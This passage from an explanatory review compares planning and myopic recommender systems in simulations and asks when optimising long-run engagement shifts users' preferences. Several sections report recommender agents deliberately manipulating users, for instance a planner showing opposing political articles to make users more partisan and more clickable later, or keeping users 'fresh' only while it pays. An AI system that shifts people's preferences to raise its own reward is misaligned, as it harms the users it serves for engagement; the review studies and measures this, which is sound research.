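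A myopic recommender that had to learn each user's type would cause some polarization by mistake. If the five users are equally common, each source starts with an average click rate of 0.22, so the first choice is arbitrary. Some users would see opposing articles before the recommender identified which side they were on.

Kasirzadeh and Evans found that a bandit-like baseline earned similar rewards to the planner, and they interpret this as evidence that other policies can do about as well without exploiting users. But the baseline starts with ten random picks, and about a third of them come from the side opposing the user's. If each opposing article multiplies the strong left user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles by 1.1, three of them raise it from 0.40 to 0.53. Some of the baseline's reward may therefore also come from polarization, even though it did not plan to cause any.

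The planner's strategy also depends on the assumption that opposing articles provoke people. Under mere exposure, right-wing articles would make left-wing users more sympathetic to the right, so showing those articles would not increase later clicks on left-wing ones. A planner might still change these users' preferences, but it would need a different method.

### Accepting less engagement now for more later

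The same mechanism explains both results. As in the earlier example of cooking and conspiracy videos, the planner accepts lower engagement at first to move the user into a state that provides more later. Carroll and colleagues suggest two general reasons why some preferences might be more profitable. The platform may have more content that suits them, or strong preferences may produce more engagement than mild ones. In their own simulation, a third reason is that users in some regions choose more consistently. Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation relies on the second reason, the strength of preferences. Sprenger and colleagues' planner used a related strategy in the network with one radical.

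A planning recommender moves users further than a myopic one only if the profitable state is also hard to reach through the recommendations that are best right now. If left-wing articles made left-wing users more partisan, a myopic recommender would polarize them too, by showing them what they were most likely to click. The planner has an advantage in Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation because users are least likely to click the articles that polarize them.

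The sacrifice is worthwhile only if enough time remains. In the example with a factor of 1.1, showing the strong left user a right-wing article loses 0.3 clicks now and adds 0.04 clicks to each later step at which the recommender shows a left-wing article. It therefore takes eight such steps to make up the loss. This fits the planner's strategy, which provokes users mainly in the second quarter of the run and then shows them articles from their own side.

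The discount factor has a similar effect. In this example, provoking the user at the start of a 30-step run is worthwhile only if the discount factor is above about 0.89, and Kasirzadeh and Evans used 0.999.

Researchers can test whether a planner gives up early engagement to gain more later by plotting engagement at each step. Such a planner should do worse than an equally well-informed myopic recommender at first and overtake it later. Kasirzadeh and Evans plot both the recommendations and the accumulated reward over time, so the strategy is visible. The totals in Carroll and colleagues' table show that planning increased engagement over the whole run, but they don't show whether or when the planner was behind. If a planner gets more engagement from the first step, the likelier explanation is that it had better information or training.

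### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Some newer comparisons of planning horizons find large differences in reward without any change in individual preferences. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user and two categories of content. The first type likes 95 percent of recommendations from category A and 79 percent from category B. For the second type, the figures are 10 percent and 81 percent. Each user's tastes are fixed, and users leave after the first recommendation they dislike.

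*Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* compares a myopic recommender with an optimal planner. The myopic recommender shows category B, because 80 percent of users will like it, compared with about 53 percent for category A. It averages 4.01 liked recommendations per user before they leave. The optimal planner always shows category A and averages 9.55. It loses nearly all users of the second type immediately, but users of the first type stay long enough to make up for the loss.

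As in the two earlier experiments, the planner gives up some engagement now to get more later, but here it changes who uses the platform instead of what anyone likes. After one recommendation, the first type makes up 90 percent of the remaining users under the planner and 49 percent under the myopic recommender. A researcher who compared only the average tastes of active users would see a large shift under the planner and could mistake it for preference drift. Tracking each user, including those who leave, avoids this error.

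The mix of users can also change without planning. In an example from De Pasquale and colleagues, a platform starts with 495 users from one group and 505 from another. Each user in the first group has a 40 percent chance of receiving a recommendation, compared with 50 percent in the second. Users who don't receive one leave, and their replacements are more likely to come from whichever group is larger. The second group gradually takes over.

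*Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026) compares a short-horizon policy with reinforcement learning when users' trust in the system can change. Reinforcement learning often earned more reward, but the short-horizon policy was competitive and sometimes did better. Reinforcement learning's advantage was more noticeable among some users who responded less to recommendations and whose trust changed less. For them, the short-horizon policy tended to make no recommendations, while reinforcement learning made them often. The comparison measures reward, not drift, but it shows that a planner's advantage need not be largest for the users who are easiest to change.

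In another recent model, both the user and the recommender learn. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulate users who can pursue healthy goals, wait, or use social media. Each user values an action by combining two estimates:

combined value = β × planned value + (1 − β) × habitual value.

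The planned value comes from the user's own model of what each action leads to, and the habitual value comes from past rewards. Here β is the weight on planning, not the consistency of choices. A brief session has a 50 percent chance of turning into a prolonged one, and prolonged sessions can have harmful aftereffects.

The recommender in this model is made up of bandit algorithms that track recent rewards and adapt as the user changes, but do not plan. In the baseline, two of these algorithms try to maximize engagement, each gaining a point when the user accepts a recommendation and losing one when the user rejects it. Livella and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. When most content was highly addictive, users under this baseline mostly settled into addiction-like behavior, choosing short-term rewards over healthier actions. When most content was not addictive,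 they gradually left the platform.

The researchers then replaced one part of the recommender with a module that gained points when users avoided content and lost points for prolonged use. This reduced addiction-like behavior, but many users eventually stopped using the platform. Letting both modules learn from every interaction produced more balanced use, and the result held when the number of content options increased from 4 to 16.

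Livella and colleagues' results show that a recommender without a planning horizon can still contribute to compulsive use, particularly when habit dominates the user's decisions. The study varied how much the user relies on planning but not how much the recommender does, so the results do not show whether a planning recommender would make the problem worse. It also classified users by their behavior, not by how much they value the content, so the results concern compulsive use and not preference drift. To test whether planning increases drift, one could replace the model's engagement-maximizing modules with a Q-learner, vary its discount factor, and record the user's habitual values.

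## When the gap between planning and greed shrinks or reverses

Planning increased drift in the simulations above because users engaged more after their preferences had changed. If users engage less after such a change, a planner loses engagement by causing it, and a myopic recommender can cause more drift than a planner.

In an invented example, every user starts fresh but can become jaded, and the catalogue contains sensational and calm items. A fresh user gives 0.6 units of engagement for a sensational item and 0.5 for a calm one. Each sensational item has a 0.2 probability of making a fresh user jaded, compared with 0.02 for each calm item. A jaded user gives 0.3 units for either kind of item and never recovers.

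The myopic recommender shows fresh users sensational items, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. After ten steps, 89 percent of users are jaded.

A planner also counts what a jaded user costs later. Suppose it shows sensational items, and let D be the extra discounted engagement that a fresh user provides compared with a jaded one. Then

D = 0.3 + 0.8γD, which gives D = 0.3 / (1 − 0.8γ).

Showing a calm item instead loses 0.1 now but lowers the chance of a change by 0.18, so it is worthwhile if 0.18γD is more than 0.1. The planner therefore switches to calm items when γ exceeds 0.1/0.134, or about 0.75. With a discount factor of 0.9, the planner gets about 4.7 units of discounted engagement per user, compared with 4.1 for the myopic recommender, and only 18 percent of users are jaded after ten steps.

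Users change with the same probabilities as in the earlier two-state example, where planning made users extreme faster. The ordering reverses here because changed users are now worth less and the item that changes them now gets the most immediate engagement.

A planner that is given the length of the run stops keeping users fresh shortly before the end. Without discounting, keeping a user fresh increases the planner's total reward only if at least three more steps follow, so the planner shows sensational items in the last three steps. In a ten-step run, this raises the share of jaded users at the end from 18 to 56 percent. Researchers who measure drift only at the last step could mistake this late change for the planner's usual behavior.

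### Which way the gap goes

A planning recommender favors preference changes that raise later engagement and avoids those that lower it. Whether this increases or reduces drift depends on what a myopic recommender would have done.

| | The change raises later engagement | The change lowers later engagement |
|---|---|---|
| The best item now causes the change | Both recommenders cause it | Planning causes less drift |
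| A different item causes the change | Planning causes more drift | Neither recommender causes much |

Carroll and colleagues' planner moved users further because the more profitable preferences were hard to reach with the slates that were best at the time.

The size of the later gain or loss also matters, because the planner changes its choice only if the discounted later effect outweighs the immediate difference. If fresh users gave 0.8 for sensational items instead of 0.6, the planner would switch to calm items only above a discount factor of about 0.91.

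Less drift isn't necessarily better for users, because the planner limits drift to keep later engagement high. If a good documentary made people lose interest in celebrity gossip they would otherwise have clicked on for years, the planner would avoid recommending the documentary for the same reason it avoids sensational items.

### One recommendation for everyone

When everyone must receive the same item, a planner can gain by bringing users' opinions closer together. The steady-state formulas in Sprenger and colleagues' network model show which users' opinions the planner shifts.

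Take two unconnected users who start at 0 and 1. The first gives the shared recommendation a weight of 0.8 and their own initial opinion a weight of 0.2. The second gives the recommendation 0.2 and their initial opinion 0.8. If the recommendation stays at u, their opinions settle at

0.8u and 0.8 + 0.2u.

The greedy recommender always shows the average opinion, so u must equal (0.8 + u)/2, which gives u = 0.8. The users settle at 0.64 and 0.96. The planner instead picks the u that minimizes the total squared distance after opinions have settled:

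(0.2u)² + (0.8 − 0.8u)².

The minimum is at about 0.94, where the users settle at about 0.75 and 0.99. The total squared distance is 26 percent lower than under the greedy recommender, and the average shift from users' initial opinions rises from 0.34 to 0.38.

For unconnected users like these, the greedy recommender settles on an average of their initial opinions, weighting each user by how much weight they give their own initial opinion. The planner squares those weights, so the stubborn user counts 16 times as much as the persuadable one instead of four times. It places the recommendation near the stubborn users because the persuadable ones will follow it wherever it goes.

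Planning doesn't always cause more drift than greed. Suppose the persuadable user also starts at 1, and a third user, who gives equal weight to the recommendation and their initial opinion, starts at 0. Greed now settles on 0.67 and planning on 0.73. Planning moves the third user further but the other two less, and the average shift falls from about 0.22 to 0.21. The same planner in the same kind of network can cause more or less drift than greed, depending on where the persuadable users start.

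The gap disappears if all users start with the same opinion, or if a change in the recommendation eventually moves everyone by the same amount. As printed, Sprenger and colleagues' theorem on when the two recommenders agree has a different condition, which the two users in the first example could meet only if both started at 0. Working through the proof shows that any shared starting opinion is enough.

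The anchor to initial opinions limits how far any recommender can move users, and researchers can calculate the limits before running a simulation. Sprenger and colleagues do so by holding the recommendation at 0 and then at 1. In the two-user example, the persuadable user can settle anywhere from 0 to 0.8, while the stubborn user can settle only between 0.8 and 1.

A recommender can have a small average effect and still shift some users' opinions a lot. In the sparsest of Sprenger and colleagues' random networks, which had a quarter of all possible connections, recommendations shifted the average user's opinion by only 0.5 percent from where it would have settled without them. The largest shift was over 92.5 percent under planning and 91.6 percent under greed, so even the most extreme drift was nearly as large without planning. Shifts were much smaller in denser networks. These percentages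 depend on the user's position on the scale, since a move from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as 100 percent and a move from 0.9 to 0.8 as 11 percent, so the largest shifts may be modest moves by users near 0.

### Harmful content outside the platform

Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, simulated a recommender that never shows harmful films but can affect whether users find them elsewhere. At each step, the user either clicks on the recommended film or rejects it and picks from all films, including harmful ones. The user's preference then moves toward the chosen film, with an anchor to the initial preference. The recommender maximizes

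(chance of a click) − λ × (chance of choosing a harmful film),

measured after preferences have settled.

Chee and colleagues took the films from MovieLens and counted a film as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "severe" in any category, such as violence or profanity. For each of five genres, they used the 100 most-rated films and 100 users whose initial preferences they estimated from ratings. The estimates were rough, with typical errors of 1.4 to 1.9 stars. The researchers assumed the rule for how preferences changed.

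They compared four policies. The long-run policy accounts for how its recommendations will change the user. The updating policy picks the best film for the user's present preferences, calculates where those preferences would settle, and repeats, which makes it the closest to an ordinary greedy recommender. The third policy picks the best film for the user's initial preferences, and the fourth picks a film at random. The table shows the average chance of choosing a harmful film at each step.

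| Genre | Long-run | Updating | Initial preferences | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 5.5% | 7.0% | 7.1% | 16.2% |
| Adventure | 4.1% | 4.5% | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| Comedy | 4.5% | 5.4% | 6.2% | 11.6% |
| Fantasy | 3.4% | 3.4% | 4.0% | 8.2% |
| Science fiction | 3.7% | 5.5% | 5.4% | 12.9% |

The long-run policy also got the most clicks in four of the five genres. In fantasy, the updating policy got slightly more clicks, 66.2 percent compared with 64.9, and the two tied on harm, although Chee and colleagues write that the long-run policy did better on both measures in all five.

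The penalty has no effect on the updating and initial-preference policies, even with λ at 100, so it does not explain the lower harm. For any fixed preference, users reach harmful films only after rejecting a recommendation, so the film most likely to get a click is also the safest. Chee and colleagues prove this for every value of λ.

The penalty also did little to improve the long-run policy. When the researchers removed it by setting λ to 0, the long-run policy still led to fewer harmful choices than the other policies, and apparently fewer than it did with the penalty. They suggest that their optimizer may have missed the best solution, or that the policy reduces harm mainly by increasing clicks. Either way, planning for long-run clicks seems to explain most of the reduction in these data. In the action genre, users rejected 19 percent of recommendations under the long-run policy and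 22 percent under the initial-preference policy. The share of rejections that led to a harmful film fell proportionally less, from about 32 to 29 percent.

The penalty matters more when two safe films would get similar numbers of clicks but only one resembles harmful content. Chee and colleagues construct such a case to prove that the updating policy can do arbitrarily badly. The user slightly prefers the film that resembles the harmful one, so the updating policy keeps recommending it, and each viewing also makes the harmful film more appealing. The other film would get almost as many clicks and draw the user away from the harmful one, but without a penalty the recommender would have little incentive to choose it.

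The study measured harmful choices, not how far preferences moved. The long-run policy worked partly by picking films that users would come to like more, so it may have increased drift while reducing harm. The result also depends on the platform having no harmful films of its own. If it had any, a planner that maximized clicks might promote them.

The long-run policy's advantage shrank when Chee and colleagues strengthened the anchor to initial preferences, because no policy could then change users much. It also shrank when they increased the pull of harmful films relative to safe ones.

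### Changes that are hard to undo

Some changes in preference are harmful because a recommender can't easily reverse them. *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2022) models a user whose interest in each item depends on the mix of items they have chosen before. The recommender shows a menu, the user picks one item, and the recommender earns a reward that depends on the item, such as advertising revenue.

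One example is a content "rabbit hole". People want more of it as they watch it, but advertisers may later pay less for it. A greedy recommender promotes it while it pays well and is then left with users who mostly want less profitable content.

Recovery gets slower as the user's history grows. A user who has made 100 choices, all from the rabbit hole, needs 100 other choices to bring its share down to half, and one who has made 1,000 needs 1,000 others. Agarwal and Brown prove that, because of such effects, no recommender can be sure of keeping up with the best fixed way of choosing menus, even if it knows exactly how preferences respond. To get the best rewards late in the run, a recommender may have to commit irreversibly before anyone can tell which items will produce them.

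They therefore set a more modest target, the best mix of items that the recommender can get the user to choose whatever the user's history. Varied mixes can generally be achieved from any history if every item keeps some minimum appeal. For preference models that a recommender can learn from a small range of histories, their algorithm's average shortfall from this target approaches zero as the run gets longer. Variety helps the recommender because it avoids histories that are hard to reverse. But the model requires a minimum amount of variety, so the result doesn't show that planning would produce variety without that requirement.

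If users forget, planning can have the opposite effect. In *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2024), old choices lose weight over time. If they lose 10 percent of their weight at each step, seven choices of other items bring any item's share below half, however long the user's history. When interest in an item also rises roughly in proportion to its share of remembered choices, the recommender can lead the user to almost any mix, including one dominated by a single item. The paper's algorithm first shows the items the user has chosen least until the history is even. It then estimates the user's preferences and moves the history toward the most rewarding items.

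These papers compare their algorithms with theoretical targets, not with a greedy recommender, and they don't measure drift. They also give a reason the gap may be smaller in practice than in theory. Under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient method can always find or even approximate the most rewarding mix that a user would keep choosing, so a trained planner may miss a profitable change in preferences.

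### Boredom

Boredom can give a planner a reason to show more variety than a greedy recommender does. In Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues' *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020), an item's value falls each time the user sees it and recovers while the user sees other things. In a simple version,

present value = base value − boredom,

and at each step the item's boredom becomes half of its previous level, or half of that level plus one if the user has just seen the item.

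Suppose a favorite song has a base value of 2 and a second song is always worth 0.9. Playing the favorite at every step lowers its value toward 1 but never below it, so the greedy recommender plays it forever and averages about 1 per step. A recommender that alternates the two songs lets the favorite recover to about 1.67 between plays and averages about 1.28. The greedy recommender misses this gain because resting the favorite always lowers the reward at the current step.

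Leqi and colleagues prove that greed is optimal, even when users get bored, if all items have the same base value and users tire of every item equally fast and recover equally fast. The greedy recommender then rotates through the catalogue, since the item shown longest ago is always the most appealing. A simulation with identical items would therefore show no advantage from planning, even with strong boredom.

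They also limit how much a recommender can lose by planning in short blocks. With the numbers in the song example, a recommender that plans w steps at a time over T steps falls short of the best plan by at most about 2T/w. Over 100 steps, this limit is 20 units for blocks of ten steps and 200 for greed (w = 1), although greed actually loses only about 27 in the example.

In this model, boredom is temporary and the base values, which represent the user's underlying taste, never change. If mere exposure also applied, constantly repeating the favorite would draw the user's taste all the way to that song, while alternation would keep it between the two songs. Alternation would then cause less drift than repetition for a user whose taste started between the songs, but more for one whose taste already matched the favorite.

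In *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation*, Xia, Peng and Wang (2026) use a language model to plan recommendations that avoid boring users. The model chooses categories based on written reflections about earlier users' sessions and on which categories the current user has already seen. A reinforcement-learning program then picks six items from the chosen categories. They tested the system on simulated users built from two sets of video-viewing records, KuaiRand and KuaiRec. A session could last up to 20 interactions, but users lost one of their remaining interactions whenever consecutive lists repeated a category.

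On KuaiRand, the system's sessions averaged 17.2 interactions, compared with 14.4 for the best of eight other methods, and its total reward was 12.3, compared with 9.8. On KuaiRec, it also had the longest sessions and the highest total reward, but it earned only 0.64 per interaction. Another method, TD3, earned 0.80 per interaction but less in total because its sessions ended after about 11 interactions.

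This resembles a planner giving up immediate engagement to keep users longer. But all eight other methods also used reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't compare planning with greed. The quitting rule rewards variety by design, and Xia and colleagues did not measure whether users' tastes changed.

Under the quitting rule, a recommender that repeated a category every time would use up two interactions per step and end the session after about 11 steps. On KuaiRec, six of the eight methods averaged fewer than 12 steps, so they must have repeated categories at most steps. Training a recommender on long-run reward therefore does not guarantee that it will learn to avoid boring its users, even when doing so would increase that reward.

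## Replacing hand-written users with trained and language-model users

Some researchers replace the hand-written update rule with a user model trained on records of what people saw and chose. Others give a language model a description of a person and have it react to a feed. Both methods can produce more complicated users than a one-line formula can, but neither provides real preferences to check those users against.

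### Inferring preferences from slates and choices

Carroll and colleagues train a user model on data a platform would have, namely the slates it showed and the items users chose. They assume a choice model but no rule for how preferences change.

Their user model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It reads a user's slates and choices so far and outputs probabilities for the user's next preference. The choice model then combines these with the next slate to predict the next choice:

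chance of choosing x = Σ (probability of preference u) × (chance that a user with preference u picks x),

with the sum running over all possible preferences. Training compares this prediction with the item the user chose and adjusts the network to make that choice more likely. The network never receives a true preference.

An error in the choice model causes an error in the inferred preferences. Suppose the model assumes that comedy fans pick comedy from an even slate 80 percent of the time and politics fans pick it 20 percent of the time. If users with a certain history go on to pick comedy 74 percent of the time, the network learns to assign such a user a 90 percent chance of being a comedy fan. But if fans actually pick their favorite 95 percent of the time, the correct figure is about 77 percent.

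Different preferences can also lead to the same predicted choice. A user who likes comedy and politics equally has a 50 percent chance of picking comedy, and so does a user who is equally likely to be a comedy fan or a politics fan. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this problem but did not find that it reduced accuracy in their experiments.

To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the program starts with a user's record and predicts the next preference. It then takes a slate from the new recommender, draws a simulated choice, adds both to the record and repeats the process. Averaging many runs gives the expected preference at each later step.

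A forecast that starts from the current preferences of a platform's users misses any changes that earlier recommenders already caused. Carroll and colleagues therefore train a second network to infer users' initial preferences from their later choices. A third network starts from those estimates and predicts how the same users would have changed under a different recommender.

They trained the model on 7,500 ten-step histories of the simulated users from their policy comparison and tested it on 2,500 others. Their benchmark was exact inference with the true update rule, which gives the best predictions possible from the same records. The learned model predicted the next preference about as well as this benchmark, even when its choice model was somewhat wrong. Larger errors in the choice model made both preferences and choices harder to predict, so a platform could compare candidate choice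 models by how well they predict real choices.

### Forecasts for an unfamiliar recommender

The model also forecast how preferences across the population would change under random recommendations, and its forecast looked similar to the true pattern. This was a fairly easy test, because about 40 percent of the training slates were identical to those in the test. The random recommender always shows an even slate, and in half of the training histories the recommender showed an even slate 80 percent of the time.

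A planner can produce histories that are rare in the logs. In the other half of the training data, each slate was concentrated around a random direction on the circle of preferences. The chance that ten such slates all fall on one given side is 1 in 1,024, so only about four of these 3,750 histories would show what happens when a recommender steadily pushes someone toward that side. Early prediction errors can also grow, because each simulated choice becomes part of the history used for the next prediction.

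The table compares the true drift under four planners with the learned model's estimates. It uses the drift measure D, calculated from Carroll and colleagues' results. A negative value means the chosen items suited users' initial preferences better than their current ones.

| Planner | From initial preferences, true | Estimated | From random baseline, true | Estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only, trained on the simulated users | 7.57 | 4.30 | 8.58 | 3.53 |
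| Engagement only, trained on the learned model | 7.64 | 7.29 | 8.23 | 5.01 |
| Penalized for drift, trained on the simulated users | −0.93 | −0.15 | 0.71 | 1.54 |
| Penalized for drift, trained on the learned model | −0.13 | 0.84 | 1.05 | 1.37 |

The learned model underestimated drift under the planners that changed users most and overestimated it under the penalized ones. For the two planners trained on the simulated users, the true difference in drift from the random baseline was 7.87, but the model estimated it at 1.99, about a quarter as large. If the gap between a planner and a myopic recommender were small, a learned model could easily miss it.

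The problem would be worse if the logs came from a single cautious recommender. In Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation, the planner made left-wing users more partisan by showing them right-wing articles. A platform that had only shown users articles from their own side would have no record of this reaction, so a model trained on its logs could not be expected to predict it. Carroll and colleagues hope real logs would cover more cases, since platforms collect them under many different recommenders.

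### KuaiSim and its clicks

KuaiSim (2023) is a simulator built from the logs of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. The app had inserted randomly chosen videos into ordinary feeds, so the logs include reactions to some videos its recommender might not have picked. KuaiSim uses a person's profile and recent history to predict responses such as clicks, long views, likes and comments. A separate module determines when the person leaves.

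In *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (October 2026), Si and Wei inspected the simulator and found that clicks varied little between users, while likes were more sensitive to users' preferences.

If everyone is nearly equally likely to click on a given video, a recommender that maximizes clicks gains little by personalizing, and a planner probably gains little by changing anyone's tastes. A study that used KuaiSim's clicks as the reward could therefore find no added drift from planning, because drift would increase the reward by almost nothing in that simulator. Using likes as the reward would be a better test.

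Response models trained on logs can also make preferences appear to change when the models have only gained information about the user. Suppose half of all users click on cooking videos 90 percent of the time, the other half click 10 percent of the time, and their tastes never change. With no data on a user, a model predicts a 50 percent chance of a click. After one click the prediction rises to 82 percent, and after one refusal it falls to 18 percent. The average across users is still 50 percent, but a researcher who treated these predictions as preferences would conclude that the population had polarized. The same model can help the researcher detect this mistake, because in logs of people with fixed tastes, the order of past clicks would not affect the next one.

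Si and Wei replaced the KuaiSim module that decides when users leave with their own rule. A user's patience falls by 2 after a set of recommendations that gets no positive response, and by 1 or 0.4 after a set that gets one. The session ends when patience drops below 1. Planners depend heavily on how long users stay, so a hand-written rule for leaving can shape what planners learn even in a simulator trained on logs.

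### Shoppers played by a language model

*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, June 2026) uses language-model shoppers to compare two kinds of recommender. Traditional recommenders score each product separately, while generative recommenders represent a product as a short sequence of codes and produce the codes one at a time, usually starting with the broadest. The language model Qwen3-8B played 4,905 shoppers choosing from 2,420 office products and 19,412 shoppers choosing from 11,924 toys and games.

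A language model writes each shopper's starting profile from a real customer's history. In each of 15 cycles, the recommender shows the shopper five products. Qwen3-8B receives these products, the profile and the shopper's recent choices, then picks a product and gives a reason. Yang and colleagues retrain the recommender on all shoppers' choices before the next cycle. Every five cycles, the language model reviews the shopper's whole history and rewrites the profile, using the original as an anchor.

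The researchers used the Jaccard index to measure how much different shoppers' recommendations overlapped. Two lists of five products score 0.25 if they share two and 0.11 if they share one. The table also gives the Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly recommendations were spread across the toy catalogue.

| Recommender | Overlap, office products, end | Overlap, toys, end | Gini, toys, start | Gini, toys, end |
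|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec (traditional) | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 | 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec (traditional) | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 | 0.760 |
| TIGER (generative) | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 | 0.970 |
| OneRec (generative) | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 | 0.916 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders generally cause less narrowing than traditional ones. The results for office products support this, but OneRec ended with the highest overlap on toys. All four recommenders increasingly concentrated their recommendations on popular products. The variety of categories shown to each shopper also fell in most cases, usually faster under the traditional recommenders.

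The range of items the generative recommenders suggested narrowed mostly in the broadest codes. Under TIGER, the ten most common first codes rose from 27 percent of office-product recommendations at the start to 87 percent at the end. In the toy data, the largest version of OneRec kept using more of its codes than the smaller versions did.

The shoppers' preferences can change in this study because the rewritten profile affects later choices. But 15 cycles allow at most three rewrites, and one made after the last cycle would have no effect. The study measures only the recommended products, so it doesn't show how much the profiles changed. Giving the language model the same test list with the original and final profiles would show this, and a run with frozen profiles would show how much of the narrowing comes from retraining alone.

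Yang and colleagues did not check the shoppers' behavior against real interactions in the same data, and they ran each configuration only once. They caution that the effect sizes are not estimates of what happens on real platforms.

### Opinions that change after each post

*Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, October 2026) measures opinions directly. It simulates 100 users who discuss remote work over 200 steps, using GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini for most runs and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for additional ones.

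The simulator stores each user's opinion as a number from −1 to 1 and translates it into one of 11 verbal descriptions. At each step, the language model writes a post for one user. For each user who sees the post, the model then receives that user's current opinion, how stubborn they are and whether they know the author, and returns a new opinion. The model has no memory of earlier posts.

The researchers recommended content in two ways. One added 200 connections to the network at the start, and the other showed each post to four people outside the author's network. They chose the connections or people either by the number of shared contacts or by a combination of network proximity and similar opinions.

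After 200 steps without recommendations, the variance of opinions averaged 0.64 over ten runs. With recommendations, the variance was 0.05 to 0.12 higher, and average extremity was 0.90 to 0.92, up from 0.80 without them. All these increases were statistically significant.

Part of the increase came from showing people more posts. Users had five connections on average, so either method raised a post's expected audience from about five to nine. When the researchers stopped each run with recommendations after the same number of exposures as the baseline, variance was only 0.04 to 0.08 higher. The study had no condition that showed posts to randomly chosen people, so the remaining difference could come from choosing similar users or from reaching people outside the existing network.

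In this simulation, a user's preference changes in the sense used here, because the stored opinion persists and affects later reactions. The language model stays the same, but its stated reaction to each post determines how the simulator updates the stored opinion.

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues also tested this rule separately by varying the author's opinion, the reader's opinion and the reader's stubbornness. Stubborn readers changed their opinions less, as intended. After a post from the opposite side, readers moved further toward their own side in 27 to 40 percent of cases, depending on the language model. After a more moderate post from their own side, they still became more extreme in 18 to 23 percent of cases.

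Two of the three language models also pushed opinions toward one end of the scale. Across all the combinations tested, each post moved readers' opinions by an average of 0.022 toward the positive end with GPT-4.1-mini and 0.029 toward the negative end with DeepSeek. The average simulated user sees about 10 posts without recommendations and 18 with them. If GPT-4.1-mini's average held throughout a run, it would move opinions by about 0.2 without recommendations and 0.4 with them. A recommender that shows people more posts can therefore increase the total effect of the language model's bias.

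### The case for language-model users

Language models can respond to differences in wording that a numerical rule leaves out. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues gave language-model readers two versions of a post in favor of remote work, one of which added a sentence dismissing anyone who disagreed. Readers who opposed remote work moved 0.23 toward the author after the neutral version but only 0.06 after the dismissive one. Most of the update rules in earlier sections would treat the two posts as identical.

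In a test with two opposed communities, changing the number of network connections within each community also changed how the agents polarized. Several standard numerical models predict no effect under the same conditions. The agents are therefore sensitive to more features of the situation than those models are, but this does not show that they respond as people do.

Training on real behavior can make simulated users more accurate. In *PersonaAct*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,719 video views by two people, had an automated agent interview them, and trained a language model to predict how long each would watch a video. They measured error as the difference between predicted and actual viewing time divided by the average of those two times, which gives a value from 0 to 2. For the first person, training reduced the error from 1.161 to 0.617.

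Removing the persona description raised the error only from 0.617 to 0.633, so nearly all the improvement came from training on the viewing records. Training reduced the average error for the first person from 6.7 to 5.1 seconds, which is still about as long as that person's median view, but left the second person's error at about 19.1 seconds. A prompt that describes someone in detail is therefore not enough to make an agent behave like that person.

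### The case against

In many studies, the prompt determines much of the reported behavior. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, had Qwen2.5-14B play 200 users over eight rounds. They used one prompt instructing users to seek out films that did not match their tastes and another instructing them to rely on the recommender. In one comparison, changing the prompt affected the variety of recommendations more than changing the recommender did. The instructions stayed the same throughout each run, so the comparison is between fixed ways of behaving and does not measure preference drift.

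Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg raised a broader objection in their 2025 review *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* Agent-based models simulate a population by giving each member its own behavior. They found that many studies using language models in this way checked only whether the behavior seemed believable. In their view, even the most rigorous checks did not adequately show that the models were accurate enough for their purpose. They also argued that language models could worsen the long-standing problems of such simulations, because the workings of language models are hard to inspect, which makes it hard to tell what caused a result.

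Despite their objection, Larooij and Törnberg used language-model agents in another 2025 study to test changes to social media platforms. Researchers can partly address the objection by measuring how agents respond to controlled inputs, as Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues did, or by comparing agents with records of real people, as Zhao and colleagues did. Measuring responses reveals the agents' update rule but doesn't show that it is realistic. Comparing agents with records does test realism, but only for the recorded behavior.

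A user model can predict the next choice accurately and still be wrong about drift. Suppose a person picks comedy 60 percent of the time. One model keeps this probability constant, while another raises it by 0.05 percentage points after each recommendation. Over the next 20 recommendations, the two differ by at most one point. A short test could not tell them apart, because even an estimate from 400 observed choices has a standard error of about 2.4 points. But after 400 recommendations, the probability in the second model has reached 80 percent. Researchers need to compare how simulated users and people change over a similar period, ideally after different recommendations.

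### No test of planning yet

None of these language-model studies varies the recommender's horizon. Yang and colleagues trained all four recommenders to predict the next product and deliberately left out the reinforcement learning that OneRec can use. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues ranked users by similarity and did not maximize engagement. Their results therefore cannot show whether planning recommenders shift preferences more than myopic ones. Carroll and colleagues did train planners on their learned user model, but in that experiment they compared planners with and without a penalty.

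Researchers could run the missing test by putting a reinforcement-learning recommender into Yang and colleagues' simulation, once with a discount factor of 0 and once with a high one, and repeating both runs with frozen profiles. The main obstacle is that a single run with the office products requires about 74,000 choices from the language model, and a planner that learns by trial and error could need many times that number. Researchers could instead train a small user model on the agents' recorded choices, train both recommenders on that model, and use the language model only for the final comparison. They would then have to check that the small model still predicts the agents' choices under the planner, because it would have been trained on choices made under other recommenders.

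## Comparing simulated drift with evidence from real platforms

The simulations make four predictions that evidence from real platforms could contradict. The first three are that greedy recommenders narrow what each person sees, push preferences toward extremes and make people more alike. The fourth is that planning recommenders shift preferences even further, at least when users engage more after their preferences change.

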